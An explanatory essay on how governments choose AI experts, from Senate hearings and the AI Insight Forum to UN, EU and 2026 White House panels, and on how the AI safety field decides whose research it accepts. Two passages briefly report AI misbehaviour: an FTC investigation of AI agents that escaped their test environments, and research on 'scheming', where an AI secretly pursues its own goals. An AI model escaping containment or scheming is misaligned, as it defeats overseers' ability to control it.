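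On that benchmark the superforecasters also expected faster progress than the experts over the longer term. They predicted 80 per cent success on eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts predicted it by 2030. Four years earlier, the superforecasters had been more doubtful about AI than the experts. They seem to have learned from their earlier misses, and the experts' advantage on AI questions may have been temporary. Both groups still expected this result much sooner than the public, who had neither technical knowledge nor forecasting skill and whose median prediction was 2037.

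### Certainty and distance

People who give advice on AI also differ in how sure they are. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a pattern called the certainty trough, named for the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from a technology. People who build the technology know its faults and are relatively unsure of it. People one step removed, such as managers and committed users, hear about the results without experiencing the difficulties, and they are the most sure. People far from the technology, or hostile to it, are also unsure. Collins and Evans similarly noted that the wider scientific community often becomes certain about a dispute before the specialists do.

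O'Donovan and colleagues expected to find this in AI, and conclude that there is more uncertainty among the researchers closest to the technology, but their published results don't establish it. They compare respondents by gender, employer, optimism, attitude to the public and belief that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, but not by how closely respondents work with the most advanced systems. They also don't measure how sure each person is. They found that researchers disagree with one another, but people can disagree even when each of them is completely confident.

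Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that roughly half of the total variation in forecasts came from experts' uncertainty about their own answers, and the other half from differences between experts. So individual experts are far from certain, and one who sounds confident on television is not representative. But nobody has yet shown that doubt about AI falls and then rises with distance from the research, as MacKenzie describes.

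It is also unclear who is closest to the research. More than three quarters of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations, but companies build the most capable models and keep much of their work secret. A professor who publishes on language models but has never worked on an unreleased one may be one step removed. The leaders of AI companies may be in the trough too, since most of them manage the work rather than run experiments. MacKenzie's pattern would explain why they sound so sure, but it doesn't show whether they are right. In Todd's scoring, their forecasts of progress were more accurate than those of more hesitant people.

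## How governments choose their AI experts

Governments have to choose AI experts before forecasters have a record long enough to show whom to trust. A legislative committee invites a witness to speak for a morning, or a president, a commission or a group of governments appoints someone to a panel that may sit for years. In both cases the outcome depends on who can nominate people, whether anyone has written down what the expert must know, who can refuse, and what the expert may do once chosen.

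### Witnesses before Congress

*How Are Politicians Informed?*, a study by Ban, Park and You in the American Political Science Review, gives the fullest account of how the US Congress chooses its witnesses. It uses records of 74,082 committee hearings and 755,540 witnesses between 1960 and 2018, and sorts the witnesses into 18 types by the organisation they came from.

Committee members and their staff first draw up a list of possible witnesses. Members of the majority party can recommend people, but the committee's chair, who belongs to that party, decides whom to invite. Since 1970 the minority's members have had the right to call their own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing, so the chair cannot exclude a point of view entirely. A committee can invite as many people as it likes and can use a subpoena to compel someone to come. Nobody needs a qualification to testify, and bereaved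 parents and film stars are invited in the same way as professors. Witnesses make a statement and answer questions, but have no vote.

Committees often know little about potential witnesses beyond where they work, so Ban and colleagues based their study on affiliation. A quarter of the witnesses were federal officials. Another 11 per cent came from state and local government, 9 per cent from corporations, and 8 per cent from think tanks and universities. Private citizens made up less than 3 per cent, labour unions about 2 per cent and religious bodies 0.6 per cent.

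To see whether these groups bring different kinds of information, the team took transcripts of House hearings from 1997 to 2016 and counted words that tend to signal analysis rather than anecdote. Federal officials and researchers used the highest proportion of such words, and citizens and religious witnesses the lowest. In testimony of average length (about 1,900 words), an official used about 32 more of them than a citizen did. Because the count measures vocabulary rather than accuracy, a nurse who correctly describes what patients did with a chatbot's advice could score lower than a lobbyist who is wrong but has a good speechwriter.

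The mix of witnesses also depends on whether the committee has a bill in front of it. When a House committee is exploring a subject without one, it calls relatively more officials, researchers and corporations. Once it has a bill, it calls more people from a wider range of groups, including more unions, trade associations and membership organisations. Ban and colleagues attribute this to the chair's aims, since the committee wants to learn about the subject before the chair has taken a position, and to find out who will support or oppose the bill afterwards. If AI hearings follow the same pattern, people who speak for those affected will tend to testify only after the committee has decided what the problem is.

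Party politics also affects who testifies before Congress. When the president's party did not control the House, the share of federal officials among witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the share of researchers rose by about two points from an average of roughly 9 percent.

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on new technologies, and a new Republican majority in the House cut off the office's funding in 1995. Afterwards, in the two committees that had used the office most, the share of witnesses from universities and think tanks fell by at least 24 per cent relative to other committees. The office's staff had helped committees understand scientific research and sort competing expert opinions, and without them the committees seem to have been worse at finding scientists. Two committees are a small sample, and the House also cut its committee staff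 heavily that year. Still, the result fits Goldman's description of the novice's predicament, since a legislature needs some expertise of its own to recognise experts.

### Six Senate hearings on AI

Congress began to hear regularly from AI experts in 2023. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines 15 hours of recorded testimony from six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach recorded each witness's affiliation and the interest they represented, then went through the testimony a few lines at a time and grouped the passages into recurring themes.

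The paper describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and at one point puts the industry's share at ten of sixteen. Its own appendix lists 21 witnesses, and the industry's share depends on whom one counts:

- Eight have "tech industry" as their only label, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft.
- Three more combine a current industry label with research, which brings the total to 11, or 52 per cent.
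- Two others used to work in the industry, which brings it to 13, or 62 per cent.

Witnesses' past and present employers are a poor guide to whose side they will take. The widest count gives nearly the same share as ten of sixteen, but it includes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, as industry voices. Both had become public critics of the company by the time they testified. The middle count includes Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

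"Overwhelmingly" is therefore too strong, but the appendix supports a different complaint, that no witness came from a union, a consumer group or a civil rights organisation. The eight witnesses without an industry label were three professors, three representatives of media companies, New Hampshire's chief election official, and David Evan Harris, a policy adviser and academic. Harris had the only civil-society label on the list, and it referred to a former role.

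Leach identifies three ways of describing AI that industry witnesses used and senators repeated. The first is as a technology with tremendous potential benefits. Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer but could not yet do so. At the second hearing Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the caveat. The second is as something inevitable, which would make laws to slow it down pointless. Blumenthal noted that some experts wanted a pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, is the belief that American companies are building a technology that carries American values, and that heavy regulation would follow China's example or help China win.

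The quotations show that senators and executives talked about AI in similar terms. They are weaker evidence that the senators got these ideas from the witnesses, because the senators sometimes spoke first. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle. William Dally, the executive from the chipmaker Nvidia whom Leach quotes using the same image, appeared at the third. Senator Chris Coons raised the danger of Chinese values in AI at the first hearing, but the start-up founder who warned most explicitly against the Chinese model spoke at the fifth. Booker and Coons may already have held these beliefs, as may most readers of business news. People outside industry also used these framings. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who signed the pause letter, valued human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

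Leach gives representative passages but does not report how often each framing occurred or how often a senator challenged one. Leach makes a reasonable case that participants in the hearings took a good deal for granted. Showing that the choice of witnesses caused this would require a comparison with hearings on the same subject that had different witnesses.

### The guest list for the AI Insight Forum

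In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, tried another format, a private "AI Insight Forum" where senators could listen together. He promised leading voices from business, civil rights, defence, research, labour and the arts. According to The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation*, 13 of the 22 reported guests were chief executives of technology companies, though that count seems to include former ones, such as Bill Gates. The guests also included the heads of the Writers Guild of America West and of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. The outlet counted only three researchers or advocates for users, one of whom was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

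Several critics disputed the idea that building a technology makes someone an authority on governing it. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called this a myth and said the builders were "among the last people" Congress should consult. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher who was on the guest list, suspected that officials wrongly assumed academics and campaigners knew less about the technology. She also expected many of the executives to repeat what their policy and communications staff had prepared. If so, the senators would get neither engineering knowledge nor an independent view. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, compared the arrangement to letting a fox design the henhouse.

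Senators complained about the procedure, which excluded the press and public and allowed senators to submit questions only in writing. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said that billionaires were lobbying Congress in private, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, thought it ridiculous for monopolists to advise on their own regulation. Their objection has merit even without suspicion of the rich, because a closed meeting with no direct questioning gives novices little chance to see how an expert responds to a challenge.

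The Senate had good reason to hear chief executives as interested parties, since they decide what their companies build and release, and a legislature that means to regulate them needs to know what they intend. But that doesn't make them experts on how AI affects workers or borrowers. Schumer also held eight more forums that autumn on narrower subjects, including work, elections and copyright, so the first forum's guest list gives an incomplete picture of whom the Senate heard. Venkatasubramanian answered that the first meeting sets the tone.

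OpenAI's Altman asked the Senate to license powerful AI models, and Blumenthal and Hawley included licences in a bipartisan proposal. Venkatasubramanian thought licences would favour large companies that could afford to obtain them. He also thought licences suited drugs better than general AI models, because drugs have a stated purpose. Senators would have needed an economist or a drug regulator to test either objection.

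### Technologists on federal panels

A month before the first forum, Mittelsteadt (2023) argued in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* that American officials relied too much on technologists, whether or not they worked for companies. Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist and policy researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, cited the membership of the federal AI bodies that Congress had created. The National AI Advisory Committee had 22 members who were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives, and four with non-technical backgrounds. Every commissioner on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was a computer scientist, a Silicon Valley insider or an official from a technical agency. A robotics expert had run the office that coordinated federal AI policy.

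Representative Ted Lieu, who was drafting a bill for a new AI agency, said that legislators lacked the knowledge to write the rules and should leave them to an agency with "tech-savvy personnel". The sponsor of a New Jersey bill wanted people with deep experience of AI to frame the state's policy. Mittelsteadt replied that AI affects medicine, transport, copyright and employment, and that no one can predict a model's effect on wages just from knowing how it works.

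The categories in these figures are loose. An executive from Silicon Valley may have no training in machine learning, which is easy to forget. Mittelsteadt's own article describes senators at the first oversight hearing as turning to "a trio of computer scientists", but the witnesses were Altman, who left university without finishing a computer science degree, Gary Marcus, a psychologist by training, and Christina Montgomery, a lawyer who was IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. All three may have been worth hearing, but only Marcus was there because of research on the mind or on machines. Some of what looks like deference to technical experts is therefore deference to people who work alongside them.

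Mittelsteadt's main example is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force. Congress commissioned it in 2020 to study a shared national supply of computing power, data and tools for researchers and students who could not afford their own. The law required the task force's 12 members to be technical experts in AI or related fields. The White House appointed people from government, universities and companies, according to OODA Loop's *White House Forms Team to Develop Blueprint for National AI Infrastructure*. The Biden administration later added an economist and a non-technical policy expert as supporting staff.

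The proposal responded to an economic concern that the high cost of computing and other barriers to entry kept everyone outside the largest companies from innovating. The Task Force's 104-page final report described in detail how to administer the resource and put its services into operation, but it covered the problem itself in two paragraphs. According to Mittelsteadt, Congress had asked engineers to solve an economic problem, and they designed a product because that is what engineers do best.

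The page count alone doesn't prove this, because Congress had told the Task Force to study how to create the resource. A panel of economists with the same instructions might also have said little about whether it was needed. Mittelsteadt adds that market research shows computing costs seldom keep newcomers out. Leach cites other scholars, who stress that almost every AI start-up depends on the computing infrastructure of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A Task Force that included economists could have examined this kind of disagreement before recommending a remedy. The example is good evidence that Congress left a relevant field out of the membership, though it can't show that the resource was a bad idea, and Mittelsteadt doesn't claim that it was.

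There is a serious argument on the other side, and Mittelsteadt accepts most of it. The federal government has long been short of people who understand computers. Its health insurance website, Healthcare.gov, failed badly when it launched in 2013. In a survey by the technology publisher MeriTalk, 87 per cent of government leaders said their agencies had significant gaps in AI resources, and half of agencies reported that earlier AI programmes had failed for lack of expertise. The shortage persists, and in December 2025 the government announced a US Tech Force to hire technologists for two years at salaries of $150,000 to $200,000, after large numbers of federal workers had left or lost their jobs. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office, called technical capacity something "we need to build out more". Recruits will be able to move on to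 jobs at the technology companies that support the scheme.

Both sides can be right because they are talking about different jobs. Agencies need engineers on staff to build systems, run tests and notice when a supplier's claims don't make sense. An advisory panel recommends goals for the government, so filling it with computer scientists won't fix a broken website. The history of the Office of Technology Assessment suggests that technical staff inside government also help it find a better range of outside advisers.

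### International and European panels

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, asked for an international review of the science of AI risk. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. The report lists 29 countries, including China but not the United States, that nominated people to its Expert Advisory Panel, along with the European Union, the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the United Nations. The panel comments on drafts but cannot veto them. The writers consider these comments and use them where they think fit. Bengio, who chairs the project, and a team of more than 30 writers had full discretion over the content, though they may not recommend specific policies. The chair has ultimate responsibility for the report.

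Companies have a limited role. Eighteen of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, reviewed the draft, as did about 30 civil society organisations. None of the writers lists an AI developer as an employer. This is a sensible compromise because it lets companies correct mistakes while leaving outsiders to decide what to print.

The review lists contributors by affiliation, not discipline, but many of their fields are well known. Of its 24 senior advisers, about 17 are computer scientists or engineers. The rest include the economist Daron Acemoglu, the sociologist Alondra Nelson, the political scientist Helen Margetts and the former Dutch politician Marietje Schaake. One of the computer scientists, Thomas Dietterich, had refused to answer the AI Impacts survey because he objected to its assumptions, so the chair did not choose only people who already agreed.

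The choice of scope also limited which experts were relevant. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition dropped these to focus on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, although it still has chapters on jobs and human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues say that the narrower scope allows more rigorous analysis and complements other efforts. It also makes specialists in discrimination or copyright law less relevant, without anyone having to reject them. Collins and Evans gave little advice on how to choose the relevant fields, and here the people who set the scope chose them.

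Bengio and colleagues name the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI among the bodies that will look at the broader questions. The General Assembly created the panel by resolution in August 2025. After an open call for candidates, the UN Secretary-General recommends 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them for three years, so governments have the final say. Members need outstanding expertise in AI or a related field and serve as individuals, not as delegates of their countries. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The resolution also asks for a range of disciplines and a balance of regions and of men and women. The panel summarises research for governments and, like the International AI Safety Report, does not recommend policies.

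The European Union's AI Act has the strictest written rules. Article 68 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, select a scientific panel of experts, and the Commission's later rules allow up to 60 members. Each must have scientific or technical expertise in AI, be independent of every company that provides AI systems or models, and be able to work carefully and objectively. The Act also requires fair representation by sex and geography. It has no comparable requirement for disciplines, though "scientific" expertise could include the study of AI's social effects. Besides giving advice, the panel can send a formal alert to the Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then use its powers to examine the model.

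The EU panel's influence over investigations helps explain the ban on company ties. Senators can discount a biased witness, who is one of several, but a biased panel member could help start an investigation of a competitor or hold one up. But the ban also excludes everyone who currently works on the most advanced models, so the panel has to learn about those models from published research, former employees and whatever the AI Office can obtain from the companies.

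### The White House in 2026

Mittelsteadt's description of American panels is now out of date. The president's science council, PCAST, has often had a majority of academic scientists. In March 2026 the White House named 13 new members, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Larry Ellison of Oracle. Twelve are executives and one, the physicist John Martinis, is an academic researcher, according to a Scientific American count cited in Daring Fireball's *Appointees to Trump’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). The physics organisation AIP judged the new council more narrowly focused on technology development. Several of the executives trained as engineers, so the council has technical knowledge, but most of its members have a large financial interest in what it recommends.

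In October 2026 President Trump set up an AI task force of senior officials, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force after his preferred name for AI. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Kupor. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to it (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). All six are members because of the offices they hold, and none has been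 an AI researcher.

| Body | Who chooses | Written criteria | Technical and non-technical members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate "Oversight of AI" hearings, 2023–24 | Subcommittee chair; the minority can call its own witnesses | None | 21 witnesses, 8 to 13 with industry ties, depending on the count |
| National AI Research Resource Task Force | White House, under rules set by Congress | Technical expertise in AI or a related field | 12 technical members; an economist and a policy expert as supporting staff |
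| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Governments and international bodies nominate the advisory panel | None printed in the report | About 17 technical and 7 non-technical senior advisers |
| UN scientific panel | Secretary-General recommends, General Assembly appoints | Expertise in AI or a related field; limits on shared nationality and employer | 40 members, no fixed split |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Scientific or technical expertise in AI; independence from AI providers | Up to 60 members, no fixed split |
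| Super Intelligence Force | President | None reported | Six reported members, none of them an AI researcher |

The Force's job is to coordinate, so it does not have to know everything itself. Trump said it would reach out to AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, a wider range of outsiders than the Senate heard from in its six hearings. But none of these groups has a seat, and no published rule specifies which of them the officials must consult or how much weight to give their advice. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the Force adopted a formal charter in mid-October.

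The Force also has no budget and no legal authority, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It answers to the president and the White House chief of staff. But some of its members have considerable powers in their own jobs. Ferguson had already opened a Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the model-testing organisation METR over AI agents that escaped from their test environments. The investigation could give him better evidence about AI safety failures than most outside experts can get, but it could also make the companies more guarded when he asks for their advice.

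## Whose research the AI safety field accepts

A minister who wants advice from an AI safety researcher will usually look for one whom other researchers already respect, so the research community has already done much of the selection. To earn that respect, a newcomer has to learn the field's vocabulary, get to know people in it, use methods they trust and publish where they read. Some kinds of work also require a company's permission to examine its models.

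Researchers don't agree on what counts as AI safety research. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that defining the field as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems conflicts with the way safety researchers and organisations talk about it. That definition would include a study of racial bias in hiring software. But people who study bias, privacy and fairness more often call their subject AI ethics, and the two camps compete for attention and money.

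### Networks and vocabulary

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue that the safety camp formed from several overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority). They say these groups merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

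They illustrate the route into the field with an imaginary computer science student. The student joins a campus society, reads books like *Superintelligence*, and follows forum debates about how to do the most good. The student then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums in their spare time. Nobody is turned away, but the student ends up knowing the jargon, the arguments and the people, while a labour lawyer with something useful to say about AI may know none of them.

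Ahmed and colleagues trace the community back to the early 2000s. They write that its ideas entered the mainstream in 2022, partly because the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to its causes. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis posted on the web forum LessWrong, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as public bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia and elsewhere began to pay for safety research. But more funders won't necessarily bring in more varied researchers if the new institutes hire from the old networks.

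Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords to classify each paper as safety or ethics. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. Based on the published figures, about half would have been if researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to field.

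That percentage probably doesn't account for many people who work on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller found that 51 per cent of the repeat authors had used keywords from both camps. Yet their percentages for safety researchers (73.5), ethics researchers (68.2) and the whole network are exactly consistent with a network of only two groups. The calculation therefore seems to have left out authors who used both sets of keywords or assigned each of them to one side.

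A different measure shows a smaller gap. Moving from co-author to co-author, a safety researcher can reach 16.9 per cent of ethics researchers within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the camp labels at random. They also warn that contact between the camps depends on very few people, because the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the camps. But the figure was still 86.4 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of that dependence comes from a few prolific authors connecting the whole network, and little of it from the division between safety and ethics.

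AI ethics and AI safety researchers can read and answer each other's work without writing papers together. To find out whether they do, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety researchers and laboratories. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other camp's positions and how far it combined the two camps' concerns. The researchers checked 272 papers themselves, though they revised some of their own scores after reading the model's reasons. They used the scores to sort the papers into four groups.

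| How the paper treats the other camp | Ethics papers (%) | Safety papers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement: little or no discussion of it | 96.0 | 94.8 |
| Radical confrontation: challenges or rejects its framing | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence: covers its concerns but does not engage with its positions | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Critical bridging: engages with its positions and combines the two | 1.2 | 2.1 |

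Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring can't detect refusal. A paper on how image noise confuses a classifier counts as disengaged because it has no reason to discuss injustice. The ethics camp does boundary-work too. In the table, ethics papers are over four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other side, for example by arguing that fears of losing control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. That comparison rests on 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers.

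When the camps engage, they often discuss values. Three in ten of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with one in ten of the disengaged papers. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making models robust against attack, which a fifth of the disengaged papers covered. An ethicist is therefore more likely to find safety researchers to talk to about whose values a model should follow than about whether it can withstand an attack.

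Vocabulary also separates ethics and safety researchers, though both want to know why an AI system produced a given output. Ethics researchers tend to ask whether a rejected loan applicant gets an explanation they can act on, and use words such as "recourse". Safety researchers tend to trace the mechanisms inside the model and write about "circuits". Someone who searches for one set of terms can easily miss the other literature, and Field's survey found that many people trained in machine learning don't know the safety terms.

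### Research with human subjects

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked what researchers in both camps think of interviews, surveys, experiments on users and other research with human subjects. They surveyed 93 people and interviewed 17. Those surveyed were 32 technical researchers, 26 sociotechnical researchers (who study AI together with the people and institutions around it), 25 specialists in governance and 10 in philosophy or ethics.

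Respondents considered four risks: programmers losing their skills, languages dying out, biased decisions in courts and hospitals, and human extinction. For each risk, they rated the usefulness of several methods on a five-point scale. Some methods involved people, such as tracking programmers' test results over several years, and others did not, such as building an automated benchmark. For a serious harm that is already happening, sociotechnical researchers rated the methods involving people 0.74 points higher than the others. Technical researchers also favoured them, but by 0.32 points less (p = 0.017), or about 0.4 points.

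Everyone's preference for human methods shrank when the harm was less serious (by 0.38) or lay in the future (by 0.33). Together, these estimates imply that technical researchers, who valued research on people less than their colleagues did, would still rate the two kinds of method almost equally for extinction and would slightly prefer non-human methods for a minor future harm.

Some of the doubts raised in the interviews were reasonable. A governance researcher called existing trials of how people use AI "really methodologically poorly designed", and a technical researcher pointed out that companies update models too often for human studies to keep up. Other doubts came more from unfamiliarity. For example, a technical researcher suspected that qualitative evidence was easier to manipulate than numbers. Technical researchers also criticised their own methods. One complained of colleagues'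 "obsession with a single metric" and said the scores they agreed to optimise were arbitrary.

Bo and colleagues then asked what had kept people from doing research with human subjects, on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. Worries about getting published averaged 1.0 and worries about careers 0.9. On this evidence, a lack of resources holds researchers back more than fear of rejection. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had given up a $300,000 study after losing a grant. Funders can still act as gatekeepers, since a grant programme that asks only for technical proposals leaves the more expensive research with human subjects unfunded.

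The averages also don't show the resistance that some people met. Several junior researchers had supervisors or institutions that discouraged human studies or saw little value in them. One doctoral student planned to "shoehorn in" the important questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "woman" research.

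Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which tries to bring technical and sociotechnical researchers together. Its attendees are probably more open to other disciplines than people who stay away, and people who volunteer for an interview about human research probably like it already. Bo and colleagues infer that the real difference between the two groups is larger than the one they measured. That is plausible, but they can't tell how much larger from a sample without the sceptics. Only seven of their respondents worked in industry. The team members also disclose that they all do research with human subjects.

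### Forums, conferences and arXiv

Safety researchers often publish outside journals and conferences, and many post their work on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, would-be members of the Alignment Forum must first earn "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. Doing alignment work for a living is not enough. This rule gives a gifted writer with no degree a better chance than a university would. But the existing members decide what counts as good, and a professor who has published only in journals must earn their trust like any other newcomer.

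David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual machine learning venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write papers for those venues, and that they were too busy. They also care about speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world".

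For most people in AI, the quick alternative is arXiv, though a newcomer to a subject generally needs an endorsement from an established author in it. The endorser vouches that the work belongs in that subject but doesn't have to check that it is correct. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section announced that it would take literature reviews and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. It said that language models had made such papers quick to write and that moderators could not keep up.

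The endorsement rule is hardest on independent researchers. A doctoral student can ask a supervisor for an endorsement, but someone outside a university may have to persuade a stranger. The rule on position papers also affects some disciplines more than others. A philosopher or lawyer with an argument but no experiment must pass peer review before posting a paper, while an engineer with a small experiment can post one straight away.

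### Access to models

Researchers need at most an endorser to post a paper, but they can't test an unreleased model without the consent of the company that built it. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the best models, and that their work can feel less relevant without access.

A company that lets outsiders test an unreleased model decides whom to admit and on what terms. It has good reasons to be selective, since a careless evaluator could leak the model or misread the results. But the evaluators it admits gain experience that nobody else can get, which makes them the obvious choice next time. Being known already probably helps an evaluator get admitted. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from the leading AI companies, according to Transformer.

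The companies also hold extensive records of how people use their products, which a pharmacist could use to learn what patients do with a chatbot's answers. Most outsiders must rely on what the companies choose to publish. A governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that much of the evidence comes from companies with a business interest in making their models look robust. People trust this evidence, the researcher said, because they assume those companies have the best scientists.

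Even inside the companies, some employees report having little more access than academics, and those who have more still need permission to publish. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company's review process involved an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, whose comments were mostly about how a paper would look. The researcher said people avoided projects they didn't expect to pass review. This is one anonymous account, but it suggests that some research never gets far enough for outsiders to judge it.

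### Does the filtering protect quality?

Transformer argues that safety researchers have become dangerously insular. Many of them live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues, funders, friends and partners are often the same people. Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in effective altruism, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the criticism comes from inside the network.

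The article gives two examples of the damage. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, ignore established conferences and so "rediscover" existing methods. Other researchers compared work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with ape language research of 50 years ago. They warned that a tight-knit community already worried about rogue AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

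Insiders have a reasonable defence. Academics long regarded AI safety as "very fringe", in Krueger's words, and insiders built their own institutions partly because the existing ones did not want them. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, said that vetting a stranger takes far more work than taking on someone he already knows. Traditional peer review isn't a reliable alternative. So many reviewers were handing papers to ChatGPT that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, had to condemn the practice. Letting nearly everyone in can also cause problems, such as arXiv's trouble with quickly written position papers and literature reviews.

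All of this is a good argument for having filters, but it doesn't show that the present ones protect quality. Most of them assess a person before the work begins, and a trusted person can still be wrong. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined whether anyone checks the claims afterwards. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result, though nine discussed their own limitations properly. Ten papers and a single assessor are very little evidence, but even the top of the margin of error puts the share of papers citing such a check at only 28 per cent.

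### A proposed code of research

Navaie thinks alignment research needs stricter rules than other AI research because it has to show that something will not happen. A model that behaves well in 99.9 per cent of tests has an excellent score, but the danger may lie in the remaining 0.1 per cent. The proposed code, written with high-reliability engineering as one of its models, has eight principles. Researchers should:

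- publish their plans, code and data;
- report failures and conflicts of interest;
- claim no more than their evidence supports;
- have an independent team try to break any major safety claim;
- keep their materials available in a stable form;
- test systems as an attacker would;
- list what remains uncertain;
- explain which decisions the result can and can't support.

The requirements increase with the stakes, so someone exploring an early idea only has to label guesses as guesses, list uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest, while someone whose claim will justify releasing a model must follow all eight principles. Researchers may withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive material, but a committee that includes independent members has to record why and set a date or condition for reconsidering. Navaie doubts that laboratories would adopt all this while their competitors did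 not. He suggests that conferences make compliance a condition of acceptance, that funders spend 5 to 10 per cent of their safety budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims, and that regulators write similar requirements into their rules.

The code would open the field in one respect, by making reputation matter less. Ahmed and colleagues found a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation, according to Navaie. Under the code, a stranger could use the published software and data to find a flaw in a famous laboratory's result, and get paid for it. Insiders would have to change their habits too. When Navaie scored eight influential papers, including work from OpenAI and Anthropic, every group of papers got zero for both full reporting and treatment of uncertainty.

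The code would also cost money, and Navaie acknowledges that it could entrench organisations that already have computing power, evaluators and private models, while shutting out researchers with few resources. He proposes grants for replication, shared testing tools, free computing time and help with preparing materials. But conferences could impose the requirements much sooner than anyone could fund this support, and in the meantime the code would mainly be another barrier to getting research accepted. No one has yet shown that papers with higher scores are more reliable, and Navaie describes the code as a proposal that still needs testing.

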